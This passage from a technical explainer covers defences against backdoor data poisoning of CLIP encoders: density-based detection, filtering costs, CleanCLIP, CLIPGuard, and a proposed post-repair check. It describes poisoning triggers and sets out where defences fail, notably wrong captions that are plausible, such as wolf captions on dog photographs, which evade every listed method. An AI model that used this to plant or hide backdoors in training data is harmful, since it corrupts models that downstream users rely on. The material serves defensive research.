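$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

With $k = 16$, an image scores 1.5 if its 16th nearest neighbour is 1.2 away and its neighbours' own 16th nearest neighbours are 0.8 away, because $1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5$. A typical image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the embeddings fill locally.

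The next table shows how well the simpler score worked with two image encoders. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that score above a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Attack | ResNet-50, AUC | ResNet-50, false alarms | ViT-B/16, AUC | ViT-B/16, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
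| Patch | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.72% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 97.10% | 11.23% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| One photograph | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |

Detection works much better with the ResNet, so Huang and colleagues suggest using one to clean the data and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. The choice of $k$ matters when much of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch holds about 200 poisoned images, which are one another's nearest neighbours, and the AUC for the patch fell to 63%. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to 99.99%.

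#### False alarms among three million pairs

Even a good detector mostly flags clean pairs if poison is rare. Take three million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 297 | 29,997 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 2,969,703 |

Only about one flagged pair in 102 is poisoned. The measured figures for the patch and the ResNet are better, but at 95% recall, only 285 of about 7,800 flagged pairs would be poisoned, or one in 27. The number of flags is also not proof that a dataset is poisoned, since this detector would flag 30,000 pairs in a clean one.

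Discarding every flagged pair is acceptable because it removes only 1% of the data. The three missed pairs are far too few for a backdoor. But if all 300 poisoned pairs concerned one photograph, the remaining three could be enough for the attack to work, as three pairs sometimes were in Carlini and Terzis's experiment.

#### Filtering and its cost

To test filtering, the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. For most other attacks it fell below 1%, but it was still 9.6% for a trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture and 15% for several triggers with different targets.

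Removing a tenth of the data hardly changed zero-shot accuracy, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the many useless pairs in web data, such as a placeholder reading "this image is no longer available" that still has its old caption. But in one case, with several triggers and a single target, linear-probe accuracy fell after filtering, from 54.4% to 47.1% on pictures of food and from 74.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10. These may be differences between training runs, but filtering could also remove too much of an uncommon concept, because its clean images, like poisoned ones, have few neighbours.

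High scores can also expose harmful data that nobody planted. The original Conceptual Captions contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Adding a trigger reconstructed from them to ImageNet pictures caused 92% to be classified under the cake caption. In a published OpenCLIP model trained on a related dataset, the figure was 99%. Control triggers reconstructed for "great white shark" reached only 45% and 13%. The control isn't quite fair, because the cake trigger started from a real cake picture and the shark triggers started from random values.

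Scanning the paper's 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, or one GPU-hour. The scan compares each image with a batch of fixed size, so the time should grow in proportion to the dataset. A collection of 5.5 billion pairs would then need about 2,400 GPU-hours, or one day on 100 processors. Training the model that supplies the embeddings takes much longer, about 100 GPU-hours for the small dataset, and retraining after the filter takes about as long again. An encoder trained on a sample might be enough to scan a larger collection, but the paper always scores a dataset with a model trained on that dataset.

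### Repairing or protecting a finished encoder

*CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes a poisoned encoder on a small set of clean pairs, so someone who has downloaded the encoder can use the method without the original training data. Besides the usual contrastive loss, it uses losses that compare images only with images and captions only with captions. These teach each encoder to recognise content without relying on the pairing, which weakens the link between a trigger and its target. According to Yang and colleagues, however, the same training on poisoned data can strengthen the attack, because it groups the triggered images together and the contrastive loss then ties them to the attacker's captions.

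*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* changes the picture instead of the encoder. Its method, CLIPGuard, relies on triggers often being small areas with a large effect on the embedding. It covers the cells of a grid one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then outlines separate regions in the most sensitive cells and paints over each region to score it. The score combines the shift in the embedding with the drop in similarity to the texts that had matched the picture best. If the score is high enough, CLIPGuard passes the painted-over version to the encoder.

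The paper compares the two methods on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the fine-tuning images poisoned. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.2 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 99.4 | 19.5 | 5.9 |
| Real object in the scene | 99.8 | 62.3 | 4.6 |
| Subtle change, correct label kept | 99.9 | 73.8 | 2.1 |

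Average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.3% to 53.4% with CleanCLIP and to 54.7% with CLIPGuard. CLIPGuard presumably loses accuracy because it sometimes paints over an important part of a clean picture. It also takes about a second per picture at the recommended grid size. Newer attacks can survive defences that work well against older ones, so a defence also needs testing against current attacks.

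### When the wrong caption is plausible

Most of these tests use a target class chosen at random, or a fixed one such as "banana", so the wrong caption usually has nothing to do with the picture. A dog photograph with a caption about wolves is much harder to find:

| Defence | What it looks for | Why a wolf caption may pass |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP | A low cosine between image and caption | The cosine is nearly as high as for a dog caption |
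| RoCLIP and OTCCLIP | A better caption in the pool | The nearest caption may also be about wolves |
| Semantic Shield | Visible features that don't fit the caption | Dogs have fur and paws too |
| Neighbourhood density | Few close neighbours | The photograph lies among many dogs and wolves |
| CLIPGuard | A small region with a large effect | There is no trigger, and the most important region is the animal |

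The worked batch from the beginning shows how small the margin is. The dog photograph had a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with the cat caption and 0.20 with the lorry caption. A threshold of 0.25 would reject the lorry caption but accept the cat caption. A threshold of 0.29 would reject both, along with the many clean pairs with vague captions.

The closest published test uses the attack with unchanged captions, which adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target. On this attack, SafeCLIP's detection step had an AUC of 46.9% with the ResNet and 44.2% with the Vision Transformer, slightly worse than guessing. The density score still reached an AUC of 97.1% with the ResNet, presumably because the patch made the images unusual, but that clue would also be missing in an attack without a patch.

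People can still find this kind of poison by checking a random sample of one concept's image-text pairs. Wrong captions pull whole clusters together only if they make up a substantial share of the concept's pairs, so a small sample is enough to reveal them. If wolf captions normally accompany 2% of dog photographs, a sample of 400 should contain about eight. If poisoning has raised the share to 10%, it should contain about 40. The dog photographs must be identified without using their captions, because a search for the word "dog" would miss the ones captioned as wolves.

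### Why removing a trigger may leave the clusters damaged

Attack success depends only on which text is nearest, so it can fall to zero while the trigger still has a large effect. Suppose that dog photographs have these average cosines (invented for the example):

| | With "aeroplane" | With "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.15 | 0.30 | dog |
| With the trigger, before the repair | 0.32 | 0.25 | aeroplane |
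| With the trigger, after the repair | 0.24 | 0.25 | dog |

If the photographs vary little, attack success drops from 100% to 0%. But the trigger still raises the similarity to "aeroplane" by 0.09, more than half the original increase of 0.17, so a user whose classes don't include "dog" might still get the attacker's label.

A repair can also remove the trigger's effect completely without helping other inputs. Chen and Zhu found drift in prompts near a backdoor's target even when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning on clean pairs can correct such drift only if the clean set covers the affected concepts. In a set of 100,000 pairs, a concept that makes up one pair in 10,000 appears only about ten times. Fine-tuning will also move embeddings for reasons unrelated to the poison, as happened in Ni and colleagues' clean training.

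CLIPGuard can't restore clusters at all, because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. If the sheep and aeroplane clusters overlapped before, they still do.

### A repair check

The papers on SafeCLIP, density-based detection and CLIPGuard evaluate defences by attack success and accuracy on whole test sets, as do the main experiments for OTCCLIP. None of these experiments measures drift or overlap in the target neighbourhood against a clean reference, so low attack success is not evidence that the surrounding clusters have recovered.

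A more complete check repeats the earlier measurements before and after the repair. It also needs a repaired control, which is the clean reference after the same repair. Any damage that appears in this control comes from the repair itself. The examiner then takes these steps:

1. Measure attack success with the trigger, if there is a known one, and also how much the trigger changes the cosines with the target and the correct text.
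2. Measure drift from the clean reference for the target, its neighbourhood and matched unrelated concepts, after fitting a rotation on separate anchors.
3. Measure silhouettes and neighbour purity for the same concepts, separately for images and texts.
4. Repeat the classification and search tests on those concepts and record which wrong results appear. If a generator or assistant uses the encoder, test that too.

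The probes must be new. If the examiner used some of them to choose the repair method or its settings, good results on those probes may not carry over to others.

Suppose the check gives these results (again invented):

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair | Repaired control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Excess drift of the neighbourhood | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
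| Silhouette of the neighbourhood | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on the neighbourhood | 80% | 81% | 89% |

The share of the damage that the repair has undone is

$$\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-\text{control}}.$$

The repair reverses 99% of the change in attack success, but only 17% of the change in drift, 25% of the change in the silhouette and 11% of the change in accuracy. It would count as a success by the usual standard, attack success, although most of the damage around the target remains. As with the benign controls, it is better to use several repaired controls than one.

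The control depends on the kind of repair. If the owner filtered the data and trained again, the control should be a model trained on clean data passed through the same filter, because the filter may have left fewer examples of some concepts. For CLIPGuard, the examiner should run all the test pictures through it, including those without a trigger, then compare their embeddings with those of the original pictures in the clean reference. This measures what users of the protected system get, including any harm from painting over clean pictures.
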